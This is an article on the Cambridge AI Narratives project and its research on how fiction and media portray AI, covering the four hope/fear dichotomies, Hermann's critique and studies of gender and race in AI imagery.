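# The Cambridge AI Narratives project: how stories shape what people think about AI

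## The project, its people and its central claim

The AI Narratives project was a British research project on the stories people tell about intelligent machines and the effects of those stories. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), a research centre at the University of Cambridge, started it in 2017 with the Royal Society, a fellowship of eminent scientists that advises policymakers and the public. The project used "AI narrative" to mean any portrayal of an intelligent machine, in fiction or nonfiction, that tells or implies a story, such as a film about a robot uprising or a newspaper article about driverless cars.

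The researchers argued that such stories shape what people think about AI, and that these views affect how real AI is researched, used and regulated. They made this argument in the Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018, "the 2018 report"). CFI then began a second project, Global AI Narratives, on how cultures outside the English-speaking West imagine AI.

### Where the project came from

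CFI opened on 19 October 2016 with £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust. *Ambitious new centre launches at University of Cambridge* (Arnstein, 2016) reported that Cambridge ran the centre with Oxford, Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley, and housed it in the School of Arts and Humanities. The people there who came to criticise extreme stories about AI worked alongside people who studied existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The centre was to work with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, according to Business Insider's *Cambridge University is opening a £10 million centre to study the impact*, and the Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015) named Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute as one of the Oxford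 partners.

By then AI was already in the news as a danger. In May 2014 the scientists Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek wrote in the *Independent*, in an article about the film *Transcendence*, that success in creating AI would be "the biggest event in human history". That December Hawking told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". Business Insider repeated the warning when it reported the plans for CFI, next to a still from *Ex Machina*, a film about a humanoid robot. When the centre opened, Guihaire (2016) reported for the AFP news agency, in *Stephen Hawking opens British artificial intelligence hub*, that it would look into "Terminator" style military droids, a reference to the killer robot of the Hollywood film series that began in 1984. CFI did plan to study the regulation of autonomous weapons.

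In a slide from *Global AI Narratives*, a presentation for recruiting partners abroad, Craig, Dihal and colleagues wrote that the team "gets really tired" of seeing that picture. In the 2018 report, they called the Terminator the image of choice for many British news outlets when the subject is AI safety. They gave no count of images to support this, and they listed a proper study of media coverage among the work still to do.

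The Royal Society came to the subject through a project on machine learning, which it launched in November 2015. Machine learning is the technique by which computers learn from data instead of following step-by-step instructions. The Society commissioned the polling company Ipsos MORI to find out what the public thought of it. Ipsos MORI's *Public views of Machine Learning* (2017) reports 978 face-to-face interviews from early 2016. Only 9% of respondents had heard the term "machine learning", though 89% had heard of at least one of eight applications, such as speech recognition or driverless vehicles. Ipsos MORI also held weekend workshops in London and Birmingham and shorter evening groups in Oxford and Huddersfield. Participants in these sessions often pictured robots that could learn, while the organisers had algorithms in mind.

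Of those who had heard of an application, 75% named mainstream media as a source and 21% named entertainment (they could give more than one answer). News was therefore mentioned far more often than film and fiction, although a news story illustrated with a picture of the Terminator arguably counts as both. These figures only show where people said they had heard about a technology. Ipsos MORI did not trace where their ideas about robots came from.

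The Society's machine learning report of April 2017 recommended support for "an informed public debate" about the technology, according to the Centre for Human Genetics' *Machine learning requires careful stewardship says Royal Society*. Claire Craig, the Society's chief science policy officer, was meanwhile giving talks on what the public wants to know about new technologies in general. The list in Craig (2017), in *Machine learning*, includes who benefits, who carries the risks and who is in control, but nothing about how the machine works. The team traced the AI Narratives project to questions raised in this public dialogue and in parallel work with the British Academy on data governance.

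### The team and the four workshops

Seven people wrote the 2018 report. Four were academics: Stephen Cave, CFI's executive director; Kanta Dihal, a postdoctoral researcher who coordinated the project; Sarah Dillon, who led CFI's programme on narratives and justice; and Beth Singler, a research fellow at Homerton College, Cambridge. Craig, Jessica Montgomery and Lindsay Taylor came from the Royal Society's policy staff. The programme of a February 2018 panel (Singler, 2018, *AI Narratives Cambridge Interdisciplinary Performance Network Panel*) gives an idea of who worked on what. Cave spoke on the "four dichotomies", his and Dihal's scheme pairing four hopes with four fears. Dillon spoke on gender, Dihal on personhood and Singler on film.

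Between May 2017 and May 2018 the team held four workshops in Cambridge and London, with more than 150 participants in all. The first, on 16 May 2017, covered which stories about intelligent machines are most common and how old they are. Most speakers were scholars of literature, history or culture, and their usual method was close reading. Gabriel Recchia instead analysed a collection of more than 100,000 film subtitles and found that control, or the loss of it, kept recurring in films about AI.

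The second workshop, two weeks later, was about earlier technologies. Scientists who had lived through the public arguments over nuclear power, genetically modified crops and climate change described how those arguments had gone. One cautionary example was the 1954 promise that nuclear power would be "too cheap to meter", which critics of the industry were still quoting decades later.

The third workshop, "AI myth and reality", was part of CFI's annual conference in July 2017 and brought in people who build AI. Speakers included Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Murray Shanahan of Imperial College and DeepMind (Google's AI research company), and Neil Lawrence of Sheffield and Amazon. The programme also included a BBC channel, the Science Museum and an arts festival. The workshop covered the role of science fiction in setting visions for AI, and how far portrayals of the technology differ from what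 it can do.

The project held its last workshop ten months later, on 3 May 2018, and presented the findings to people who talk about AI for a living. They included journalists from the BBC and the *Economist*, a graphic artist and an official from the government department for digital policy. The group discussed how to talk about AI and what researchers and communicators could do to improve the debate.

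### What kind of document the 2018 report is

The Royal Society published the report on 11 December 2018. In its press release, *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), the Society dated all four workshops to 2018, although three took place in 2017. It also called the report a "review", which readers could take to mean a systematic review, in which researchers search the literature by a fixed procedure and weigh everything they find. The team said plainly that they had not done this. The report is a synthesis of what people said at the workshops, with references to published research where the team had them. It covers only the English-speaking West, mainly the UK.

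That makes it a good record of what a large and well-informed group believed, but much weaker evidence that the beliefs are correct, because the organisers chose whom to invite and what to write down. Four outside experts reviewed the text before publication, but two of them already had links to the project or to CFI. Amanda Rees, a sociologist at York, had spoken at the fourth workshop. Zoubin Ghahramani, by then at Uber, had been CFI's deputy director at its launch, as the Cambridge Machine Learning Group's *Zoubin Ghahramani and Adrian Weller involved with the Centre for the Future* (2016) records.

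### The claim, link by link

The team borrowed its definition of a narrative from the literary theorist Mieke Bal, who includes pictures, events and objects as well as texts, as long as they tell a story. It defined "AI" just as broadly, as any machine to which someone has ascribed intelligence, including robots, androids, cyborgs and the clockwork automata of earlier centuries. These broad definitions let a historian compare Homer's golden handmaidens with an advert for a voice assistant and look for what they share.

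It also causes a problem for the causal claim. In one place, the 2018 report describes narratives about AI as how the technology is "portrayed and perceived". If perceptions are already part of the narrative, then "narratives shape perceptions" is partly true by definition, and no survey could refute it. The claim is only worth testing if portrayals are defined separately from what people believe.

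Kept apart in that way, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A small number of stories dominate what people read and watch about AI.
2. Most people know little about the technology, so they judge it by their own experience of existing products and by the stories in circulation.
3. The hopes and fears that result affect how far people trust AI and whether they adopt it.
4. Regulation follows, because policymakers respond to stories that resonate with voters, or because the same stories have influenced the policymakers themselves.
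5. Research follows too. Money goes to whatever the stories have made prominent, and fiction may affect who enters the field and what they choose to work on.

A story can influence a law by shaping public opinion, but it can also do so without changing public opinion, through a minister or a programmer who watched *The Terminator* as a teenager.

The team worked mostly on the first link. Its members were trained to interpret stories and had together read and watched a great many. Even for this link, the evidence on fiction was better than the evidence on news.

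For the second link, they had the Ipsos MORI findings and soon added their own survey. *Scary Robots*, from January 2019, examined what the UK public believes AI is and how far people subscribe to the utopian and dystopian stories. The survey directly tests whether the beliefs match the stories, but it cannot show that the stories produced the beliefs, since someone may fear losing a job to a machine for reasons unrelated to films.

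The 2018 report relies on analogy for its claims about trust, adoption and regulation. The second workshop supplied three cases in which talk about a technology seemed to have affected what happened to it, but the team acknowledged that these accounts reflected "the experiences of individuals". Nobody had measured whether a change in AI stories led to a change in AI policy. There was a little more evidence about researchers, because Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard had done qualitative work on what AI scientists read. The team considered science fiction's influence on these scientists significant, and called for a large quantitative survey to establish it.

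People stated the claim much more firmly in some documents than in others. Midway through the project, the policy adviser Susannah Odell wrote for the Royal Society that narratives can affect the course of a technology "in subtle ways". According to the summary of the 2018 report, exaggerated hopes and fears "may contribute" to misinformed debate. *Global AI Narratives*, the Templeton World Charity Foundation's public description of a grant for the follow-on project, makes a stronger claim, although no new evidence on the link had appeared in the meantime. It says that perceptions of AI "will largely determine" how different regions develop, use and regulate it.

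### What the projects produced

The main publications up to 2023, with dates for the two books from Cambridge Digital Humanities' *Dr Kanta Dihal*, were these:

- **July 2018:** an essay by Cave and Dihal in *Nature* on 3,000 years of imagined robots.
- **December 2018:** the 2018 report.
- **January 2019:** *Scary Robots*, on the beliefs of the UK public.
- **2020:** *AI Narratives*, a book on the history of imaginative thinking about intelligent machines, with Cave, Dihal and Dillon as editors.
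- **2020:** Cave and Dihal's *The Whiteness of AI*, on the tendency to portray AI as white in colour, ethnicity or both.
- **2021:** *Race and AI*, in which Cave and Dihal discuss what designers and storytellers could do about that tendency.
- **2023:** *Imagining AI*, a second book with Dihal as co-editor.

### Who paid

The Leverhulme Trust's grant to CFI funded Cave, Dihal and Dillon during the first project. The Templeton World Charity Foundation funded Singler through a Cambridge institute for science and religion. The foundation then awarded $229,960 to Global AI Narratives for December 2018 to July 2021. Dihal directed that project, which planned ten regional workshops.

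The other large sum came from the AI company DeepMind, which gave £175,000, according to the table of grants in *AI narratives*, a case study in REF 2021, the UK's national assessment of university research. This was almost the same as the main Templeton payment of £174,955. Smaller amounts came from the Ada Lovelace Institute (£8,500), the consultancy PwC (£3,000) and the Royal Society (£2,013), among others. The table does not link DeepMind's money to a particular piece of work, but the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) describes Global AI Narratives as jointly funded by Templeton and DeepMind. The links between the centre and the company have continued. Henry Shevlin, who spoke at the fourth workshop and later became CFI's associate director, took a job as a philosopher at DeepMind from May 2026, according to Varsity's *Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for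 new 'Philosopher' role*.

A company that sells AI has an interest in the public worrying less about killer robots, and the Society's press release presented more diverse stories as a way "to secure public confidence" in the technology. None of this shows that DeepMind influenced the findings, and a company seeking good publicity would be unlikely to commission the project's papers on racial stereotypes in AI imagery. In the 2018 report, the team itself called for research on who benefits from AI narratives and why, and suggested starting with who funds and spreads them.

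## The hopes and fears that recur in stories about AI

The claim that stories shape AI starts from the observation that a few of them recur. *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), by Cave and Dihal, makes the most detailed case for this and bases their four dichotomies on 300 works of fiction and nonfiction. *Scary Robots*, their survey of the British public, states that the scheme covers only English-language Western narratives.

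### The four dichotomies

- Immortality and inhumanity: People hope that AI will keep them alive and healthy for much longer, for example by discovering new drugs. They fear that someone who extends their life this way will lose their identity and end up more machine than human.
- Ease and obsolescence: People hope that machines will take over the work nobody wants to do. They fear that the machines will take the rest of it too, and that nobody will need them any more.
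- Gratification and alienation: People hope that AI will entertain them, keep them company and satisfy their desires. They fear that humans will come to prefer machines to each other.
- Dominance and uprising: People hope that AI will give them power over others, through smarter weapons and stronger defences. They fear that this power will turn on its owners.

Each hope leads to the next. Someone who expects to live a long time wants to be free of drudgery, then wants something pleasant to do with the free time, and then wants to protect this way of life from other people.

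Cave and Dihal say that control connects each hope to its fear. Their earlier essay for *Nature*, *The automaton chronicles* (Cave and Dihal, 2018), explains that people want machines that can do everything humans can do, and more, but still serve them. It describes this as a wish for beings "superhuman in capacity, but subhuman in status". A perfect servant or soldier needs intellect and agency, but the more a machine has of these, the harder it is to be sure that it won't refuse to serve.

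Loss of control explains the pairing of dominance and uprising very well, and the other pairs less well. In stories of inhumanity, a person loses control over what they are turning into, though no machine rebels. In stories of obsolescence and alienation, the machine may obey perfectly, and people suffer because it does its job so well. "Control" therefore means different things in different pairs, and it helps to ask who has lost control of what in each.

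The paper's abstract gives the number of works but does not explain how Cave and Dihal chose or coded them, or how many fall under each heading. It refers to "some of the fundamental hopes and fears", so they were not claiming to have found them all. A survey of 300 works is enough to show that these eight ideas are widespread, but a count would be needed to show that they are the most common. Other readers would have to sort the same works independently and get similar results to show that the pairs are more than a neat arrangement.

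### A story that fits and a story that does not

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", fits the scheme well. In the play, a factory makes artificial workers, called robots, out of synthetic living matter. The factory's manager, Domin, predicts that they will make goods almost free and release everyone from work, which is the hope of ease. Ten years later, robots do most of the work, women have stopped having children, and humans have become obsolete while the robots still largely obey orders.

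Meanwhile, governments hoping for dominance have bought robots and used them as soldiers in their wars. Then Domin's wife Helena, who pities the robots, gets one of the factory's scientists to make some of them more like people. The altered robots resent their status and lead an uprising. They kill every human except a builder who still works with his hands.

*R.U.R.* thus contains two of the four pairs, and in both the hope comes before the fear. The scheme doesn't cover the company's role, though. Domin's colleagues could have stopped production long before the revolt, but they kept filling the orders that came in. A reader could reasonably take the play to be as much about business as machines.

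E. M. Forster's short story *The Machine Stops* fits less well. Forster published it in 1909 (the Royal Society's 2018 report gives 1928, the year he reprinted it in a collection). People live underground in separate rooms, where a vast Machine brings them food, air, music and conversation. They have ease and gratification, but also plenty of alienation. One mother is reluctant to travel to see her son. People start to worship the Machine, and when it breaks down, those who depend on it die.

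The Machine wears out without ever turning against anyone, and nobody remembers how to repair it. This is a fear of AI failing after people have come to rely on it, which is close to the opposite of an uprising. It is not quite a fear of obsolescence either, because the Machine badly needs competent humans and there are none left. One story does not refute a classification of 300 works, but the scheme has no obvious place for this danger, which engineers take seriously.

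### Counting words in films

Recchia found that control is a recurring motif in the subtitles of AI films, which is a second line of evidence that control matters. The Royal Society's report covers the analysis in two sentences. It names the dataset, the Open Subtitles Corpus, but doesn't give the words Recchia counted, the number of AI films, or any figures for films on other subjects.

The comparison with other films matters most, because characters also talk about control in films about aircraft, epidemics and marriages. The motif is only evidence of how films portray AI if it is more common in AI films than elsewhere. Subtitles record only speech, so counting words in them can show that characters keep talking about control, but not whether a machine has escaped its owner or is following a villain's orders.

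The method's advantage is that it depends less on which works a scholar knows and likes, although someone still has to decide which films are about AI. Counting is most useful alongside reading. *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*, by Peiro, Loup and Aroles, has since combined computational text analysis with close interpretation for a large set of films.

The Cambridge team also wrote that Recchia's finding "directly reflected" the Royal Society's public dialogue on machine learning, but the match seems looser than that. The public's questions in such dialogues, such as who benefits, are mostly about the people in charge, while the robot films the team discusses are more often about machines that nobody controls.

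### From golden attendants to the Terminator

The 2020 book *AI Narratives* begins with Homer. In the *Iliad*, from around the eighth century BCE, the god Hephaestus has intelligent golden attendants that can speak. Writing in *AI Narratives*, Genevieve Liveley and Sam Thomas stress that human minds set the limits of what Homer's self-sailing ships can do. Cave and Dihal think that the ancient stories mostly expressed simple hopes for obedient servants and tireless soldiers. This reading may be too cheerful, because Hephaestus's devices serve the gods well but usually cause trouble once they reach mortals, as History Today's *Tyrants and Robots in Ancient Greece* points out. Western Europe then lost the skill of making automata for perhaps a thousand years, while Byzantine and Islamic craftsmen preserved it. Western Europeans came to associate automata with foreigners and regarded the machines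 with wonder and suspicion. According to legend, the medieval scholar Roger Bacon built a bronze head that could answer any question. Such stories end with the head's destruction, sometimes by a frightened layperson.

Automata were most popular in Europe from the late seventeenth to the early nineteenth century, and some of the best were frauds. Jacques de Vaucanson's mechanical duck of 1739 seemed to digest its food but released ready-made pellets from a hidden compartment. The chess-playing Mechanical Turk of 1770 had a person inside. Fiction took up the theme of deception. In E. T. A. Hoffmann's *The Sandman* (1816), a man kills himself after discovering that the woman he loves is an automaton. In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), a biological creature turns on its maker. Later stories of rebellion include *R.U.R.*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), with its murderous computer HAL 9000,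 and *The Terminator* (1984). Cave and Dihal call rebellion the most potent fear about AI, but on this timeline it is fairly recent. People have imagined intelligent machines for nearly 3,000 years, and the earlier stories had more to do with hubris and trickery.

### Why the machine has a human body

Most of these machines look like people. The Cambridge team called this embodiment and offered three explanations in the 2018 report. People in the West tend to think of humans as the most intelligent animals, so they imagine other intelligent beings in human form, as they do with gods and angels. Storytellers also give machines human jobs. Homer's attendants do the work of servants, and C-3PO in *Star Wars* is a translator and diplomat, so it's natural to depict them as metal versions of the people they replace. Finally, film and television need bodies to show. Viewers easily sympathise with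 the robots in the series *Westworld* because human actors play them.

If the camera is an important cause, AI without a body should be more common in print than on screen. The team's main counterexamples do all come from prose: Forster's Machine, the mainframe computer in Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*, and the benevolent Minds that run society in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels. But an actor's voice seems to be enough for film audiences. HAL 9000 has no human body, and in *Her* (2013) a man falls in love with an operating system that is only a voice.

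Some quantitative evidence supports the general pattern. Wright (2022), in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, summarised a computational analysis in which Hirotaka Osawa and colleagues identified four types of fictional AI. The most common was a human type, which looks like a person, speaks well and has an independent role in society. The others were simple automated machines, "buddies" that help people with tasks, and infrastructure that runs facilities in the background. Forster's Machine fits the infrastructure type.

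Engineers have been less attached to the human shape than novelists have. William Grey Walter built robot tortoises called Elmer and Elsie in the late 1940s, and more recent robots have sensors modelled on whiskers. A robot's shape affects which worries come to mind. A humanoid robot's appearance raises questions of gender and race, and it can carry a gun. Cave and his co-authors suggest in *Scary Robots* that picturing AI as humanoid may lead people to worry about killer robots instead of biased algorithms.

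### Hermann's objection: the stories are not about AI

All of this assumes that stories about intelligent machines tell us something about attitudes to such machines. Isabella Hermann, then at the Technical University of Berlin, thinks that reading science fiction this way often gets it wrong. She raised the issue in *Beware of fictional AI narratives* (2020), published in the same journal as Cave and Dihal's classification, and made the argument at length in *Artificial intelligence in fiction* (2021).

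Hermann starts from a film's need for a hero, a victim or an enemy. A fictional machine can be any of these because the writer can give it whatever qualities the plot requires. Writers begin with a human drama and invent the AI that suits it. A film robot is conscious or moves like a dancer because the story calls for it, so these traits are not evidence about real robotics. In *Ex Machina* (2015), a programmer working alone in the wilderness builds Ava, a robot who charms a young man into helping her escape. The filmmakers needed viewers to see that Ava was a machine and then to forget it, as the young man does. They designed her for that effect, not as a proposal for a real robot.

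The machines that people remember fit this account. Hermann cites a representative 2019 survey in which the German Informatics Society asked Germans to name the best-known AIs in science fiction. The leading answers included the Terminator, but also R2-D2, a squat robot on wheels that communicates in beeps, and KITT, a talking car. They all have a personality or superhuman abilities.

Hermann also argues that the machines are often metaphors. In Steven Spielberg's *A.I.* (2001), a crowd watches people torture discarded robots in an arena. Hermann takes the robots to stand for human victims of cruelty, so viewers who only wonder whether robots need rights have missed that the scene is about people. The android Data in *Star Trek* stands for anyone who wants to be accepted as an equal. Hermann also cites a reading of HAL 9000, which blames its failures on human error, as a portrait of organisations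 that cannot admit their own faults. VIKI, the computer in *I, Robot* (2004) that decides to sacrifice some humans to save humanity, serves as a criticism of ethics that considers only the total benefit. Regular readers of science fiction know these conventions, but other people may not.

Hermann argues that taking the stories literally hides the people behind the technology. Hermann borrows the term "sociotechnical blindness" from Johnson and Verdicchio for the belief that AI systems took their present form without human intervention. Someone who worries that a robot like Ava will manipulate people for its own purposes may not notice software that already manipulates people for a company's purposes. The real dangers Hermann lists are things that governments and corporations do to people with AI, such as scoring, surveillance and discrimination. Debating robot rights also draws attention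 away from the badly paid workers who label data and filter violent material.

One of Hermann's targets is Cave and Dihal's recommendation that narratives about intelligent machines "should broadly reflect the actual state and possibilities of the technology". Hermann agrees with this for science communication but rejects it for fiction, because it would strip the stories of their metaphors and make novelists responsible for a job that belongs to politicians, scientists and science communicators.

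Hermann then gives an example from Cambridge of science communication that fails the test. *Ghost in the Machine* (2019) is a documentary by Beth Singler of the AI Narratives team, made with CFI. It combines expert interviews about machine consciousness with a fictional plot in which an AI, played by a child, tries to trick a researcher into letting it out. Hermann asks what a film meant to inform people gains from this, since it suggests that AI is a creature with a will of its own instead of something people build.

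### What the Cambridge researchers can answer

Their best reply is that a story can affect people who misunderstand it. The project's central claim is about influence on audiences, and a viewer who takes *The Terminator* as a warning about robots may fear robots whatever the director intended. Hermann's complaint depends on this too, because the films would not distort anyone's picture of AI if nobody took them literally. The two sides therefore agree about the danger and disagree mainly about who should deal with it.

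The Cambridge researchers can also say that they never treated fiction simply as a forecast. Cave and Dihal wrote in *Nature* that the stories reveal people's emotional responses to AI. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, Dihal calls Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which are supposed to keep his fictional robots safe, a storytelling device, and adds that there would be no story if they worked. Hermann makes the same point. Dihal's chapter in *AI Narratives* also goes beyond a literal reading by exploring how slavery has influenced ideas about intelligent machines. *Humanizing Machines and Dehumanizing Humans* summarises the chapter's central paradox: the machines are less than human because they are tools, and more than human because they are cleverer and stronger than their owners. And some of the 300 works are nonfiction, so an argument about drama and metaphor doesn't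 apply to them in the same way.

Dillon's position is more open to criticism. In the same university article, Dillon describes science fiction as a large body of thought experiments about what might happen with AI, and as "an important dataset". Hermann does not object to thought experiments. But writers choose events because they are exciting, so a dataset of stories would be a poor guide to how likely those events are. It can still usefully suggest possibilities that nobody had considered.

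Hermann's claim that autonomous machines distract from the real risks also depends on the technology of 2021. It gets weaker as AI systems do more without supervision, and a story about losing control of a machine may then be relevant literally as well as metaphorically. Hermann's argument about drama and metaphor doesn't depend on what machines can do.

That argument is a problem for the classification. If *R.U.R.* is partly about factory workers and *Ex Machina* is partly about how men treat women, then filing them under "uprising" records the plot, but not necessarily what the writer or the audience feared. Counting such plots could make fear of AI look more common than it is. To find out, researchers would have to ask viewers what they thought the film was about. The analysis by Osawa and colleagues suggests the problem may be large. The human type of AI was the most common in their analysis,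 and according to Wright, this type usually serves as a metaphor for humans.

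## Why a few stories dominate and who is missing from them

Hermann's point that a film needs a hero, a victim or an enemy is one explanation for why stories about AI are so alike. The Royal Society's 2018 report offered a similar explanation and added two more: the economics of film and news, and who gets to tell stories.

### Money, conflict and access

Film and television are expensive, so studios prefer projects that resemble earlier successes. The team quoted Lana Wachowski, co-director of the *Matrix* films, as saying that "originality cannot be economically modelled." The team's own example was the *Terminator* series, which was about to reach its sixth film. News outlets with shrinking advertising income also need headlines and pictures that readers recognise at once, and editors in a hurry use whatever pictures the stock library has.

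The team called this the economic constraint. The literary constraint is that conflict holds people's attention, and in a perfect world nothing goes wrong, so little happens. This makes gripping utopias hard to write. Banks managed it in his Culture novels mostly by setting the plot at the edges of the happy society, where it meets less happy ones.

The social constraint is that women and people of colour often have less access to training, money and influential platforms. Few of the best-known stories are aimed at them, so they may take less interest in AI even though it could affect them.

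All of this is plausible, but the team gave no figures for it and didn't say which constraint matters most. If money is the main obstacle, novels and short films should be more varied than blockbusters, and the team's examples of unusual stories fit this. *Conceiving Ada* (1997), an independent film, has a female AI researcher and an AI that takes the form of a dog and a bird. *Robots of Brixton* (2011) is a short film about robots as an underclass in south London. M. John Harrison's Kefahuchi Tract novels imagine human intimacy with algorithms. If a taste for conflict matters more, it should affect cheap stories as much as expensive ones and be about as strong in every country.

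The team thought the economic constraint could loosen, because one unconventional hit would give studios a new model to copy and Netflix had made it easier for small productions to find a large audience.

### Narrative injustice

Participants in the workshops used the term "narrative injustice" for what leaves certain groups and kinds of story under-represented. They discussed three forms of it:

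- Some groups are less likely to have written the stories that everyone knows.
- Some groups are less likely to appear in them as protagonists.
- The stories may repeat stereotypes and other biases.

One of the team's examples of a stereotype is *Ex Machina*, in which a man with no special expertise decides whether a female robot has human-like intelligence. Her maker chose him because he would find her attractive. Another is an advert in which a mother sets up Amazon's voice assistant Alexa to tell the father how to look after their child while she is out. The advert is a fair example, but *Ex Machina* is more doubtful because a viewer could easily see it as an attack on the men in it.

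People can always argue about stereotypes in this way. Authors and protagonists are easier to count, and for films about AI, CFI researchers later counted how many of them were women.

### AI scientists in a century of films

For *Who makes AI?*, Cave, Dihal and colleagues started with 1,413 films from 1920 to 2020 that had earned a lot of money or won prizes. According to Barker's *How do you picture AI scientists?*, they drew on lists from publications such as the *Guardian*, *Science* and *Wired UK*. They defined AI as "autonomous technology", which included the Terminator but excluded Frankenstein's monster. They judged a character's gender by the pronouns used in the film, and a director's by how the director presented when the film came out.

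AI appeared in 142 of the films, and 86 of these showed or mentioned someone who had made it. The researchers counted 116 such "AI professionals", of whom nine (8%) were female. Some of the 116 aren't human. The 107 male professionals include ten robots, aliens, animals or AIs, and nine corporations run by men. The nine female ones include an alien from a *Transformers* film and an emoji who runs a company in *The Emoji Movie*. Counting only humans leaves 88 men and seven women, so the female share changes little, to 7%.

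Cave and his co-authors compared their 8% figure for female characters with the real AI workforce, which is 22% female. But their figure covers a century of films, while the workforce figure is recent. All nine female characters date from 1997 or later, six of them from 2013 to 2018, so using only recent films would be fairer and might show a smaller gap.

Women directed only two of the 142 films, *Jupiter Ascending* and *Captain Marvel*, each with a co-director the study counts as a man. This result depends heavily on how the study counts Lana and Lilly Wachowski, who are transgender women. It counts each as a man for films made before she came out. If it had used their present gender, women alone would have directed *Jupiter Ascending* and three *Matrix* films, still a small share of the total.

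Five of the nine women in the films work for a man or are the wife or daughter of a male genius. Cave and colleagues wrote in their report that three of the nine die or sacrifice themselves for the plot, but their blog post, *Who Makes AI?* (2023), lists four. The post adds the heroine of *Transcendence*, who gives her life to shut down the AI that her husband has become. With only nine women, one film changes the share who die or sacrifice themselves by 11 percentage points. The researchers also classed 38 of the 116 professionals as geniuses, only one of them female. If gender made no difference, about three of the nine women would be geniuses, so this gap could easily be chance.

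The researchers argue that such films put women off careers in AI, but most of their evidence isn't about those films. They cite a survey in which 63% of women working in science and technology called Dana Scully, the scientist in *The X-Files*, a role model. The company behind the series, 21st Century Fox, co-wrote the survey. Also, surveying women who did become scientists can't show what kept others away. More helpful research by Lin Bian and colleagues found that women lose interest in a field when people describe it as needing brilliance, but it tested messages about careers, not films.

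### *The Whiteness of AI*

The team's main work on race is *The Whiteness of AI* (2020), which relies more on interpretation than on counting. In it, Cave and Dihal claim that most portrayals of AI in the English-speaking West are White (the ethnicity), white (the colour), or both.

They began with evidence that people see race in machines. Christoph Bartneck and colleagues had altered pictures of a humanoid robot to match Black or White skin tones, then asked people to name its race. Between 53% and 70% named the race that matched the colour, and no more than 20% answered "does not apply". In related experiments, people played a video game in which they had to shoot armed targets and spare unarmed ones. The players showed a bias against Black-coloured robots similar to the one earlier players had shown against Black people.

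Cave and Dihal then looked for Whiteness in four places:

- Robots: Most of the well-known humanoid models have white casings or European features.
- Chatbots and voice assistants: ELIZA, a program from 1966, used standard middle-class English. A former Apple employee recalled asking about African American English for Siri and hearing that Apple's products were "for the premium market".
- Stock images: In April 2020 they searched Google for "artificial intelligence" in a browser that hid their location and search history. Among the top results, two pictures showed human hands, both White, and two showed humanoid robots, both white. Adding the word "robot" to the search made the pattern stronger.
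- Film and television: White actors played the Terminator, the *Blade Runner* androids and Ava, and voiced HAL 9000.

Four pictures are limited evidence, and a robot's white plastic doesn't by itself show that it is meant to be racially White, since many household appliances are white too. The films are better evidence, but most Hollywood leads have been White, so AI characters need to be compared with other characters to see whether they are White more often.

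Cave and Dihal anticipated this objection. They accept that White film-makers often treat Whiteness as the default, but say this can't be the whole explanation, because the same industry has often portrayed aliens as non-White. Their examples include Ming the Merciless, the East Asian-looking tyrant in *Flash Gordon*. They therefore suggest that Western culture associates White people with intelligence, professional skill and power, the qualities it expects of AI. On this view, White audiences can't imagine being overtaken by machines that look like people they consider inferior. Cave and Dihal also suggest that AI lets White people imagine a life of ease without servants of colour, and so leave people of colour out of that imagined life altogether.

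The argument from aliens depends on a few cases that fit it. Superman is also an alien, and he is White. The two further explanations are hard to reconcile, since one depends on people imagining the machine as their superior and the other on people imagining it as a servant. Each could be true of different stories, but together they would explain a White machine in almost any role, so it is hard to see what evidence would count against them. Cave and Dihal themselves said that their interpretations needed further investigation.

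"The Whiteness of AI" lists three possible harms of portraying machines as White. These portrayals could strengthen the association between Whiteness and intelligence, and so affect who applies for and gets jobs in AI. They could place people of colour below machines in a social hierarchy, which would matter when software makes decisions about them. They could also direct public concern towards White professionals who may lose their jobs, when marginalised groups are likely to suffer more.

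The experiments with robots show people applying their existing prejudices to machines. They don't establish any of these harms, and the first two would require influence in the other direction, from pictures of machines to the treatment of people. Cave and Dihal mostly wrote "could", and introduced part of the argument with "we might speculate". Dihal was firmer in the University of Cambridge's announcement of the paper, predicting that people of colour will find it harder to build careers in AI because the technology seems White.

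### Replies to the paper

In *More than Skin Deep*, the philosopher Shelley Park (2021) accepted the general argument but called for more detailed work on how Whiteness combines with gender and other characteristics, and on the many ways a machine can come across as White. *Ex Machina* illustrates why this matters. Besides Ava, the film has Kyoko, a silent robot servant with East Asian features, whose maker also uses her for sex. The term "White" doesn't describe Kyoko or fully describe the film's attitude to race.

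Cave and Dihal answered in *Race and AI* that portrayals can be varied without being diverse. White characters, and machines that look White, can be heroes, villains, lovers or servants, and audiences see them as individuals. People of colour get a narrower range of stereotyped roles, and audiences see each of them as representing a whole group. Kyoko fits this answer fairly well. The answer also makes the original claim harder to refute, because a film with robots of several races could still count as evidence for it.

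The online magazine Quillette published a hostile reply, *The White of the AI* (2021), whose subheading describes the essence of AI as "the automation of mathematics and logic", not White oppression. That may be true of the technology, but Cave and Dihal were writing about how people picture it.

### The stories scholars miss

Counting characters can show who is absent from existing stories, but not which stories nobody tells. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 scholars online about these missing stories in the summer of 2020. Their fields included computing, literature, education and AI ethics, and 16 of them did not identify as male. The researchers made clear that they had studied experts' opinions of the stories in circulation, not the stories themselves.

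The scholars agreed that the familiar stories go to extremes, with AI either solving every problem or destroying jobs and people. They blamed the media, science fiction writers and large technology companies. One scholar suggested replacing the word "AI" in a story with "software" to see if it still made sense. One spoke of a "story crisis", a phrase Chubb and colleagues borrowed for their subtitle, though they doubted that "crisis" was the right word for something so long-standing.

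When asked what was missing, more than half of the interviewees mentioned AI in art and creative work. Others wanted stories about teaching, health care, climate change, social justice or spiritual life. Several wanted more about routine uses in farms, factories and postal sorting. One interviewee with very poor eyesight was eager for self-driving cars but had a partner who hated the idea, a disagreement that would make a good story about AI without a robot uprising.

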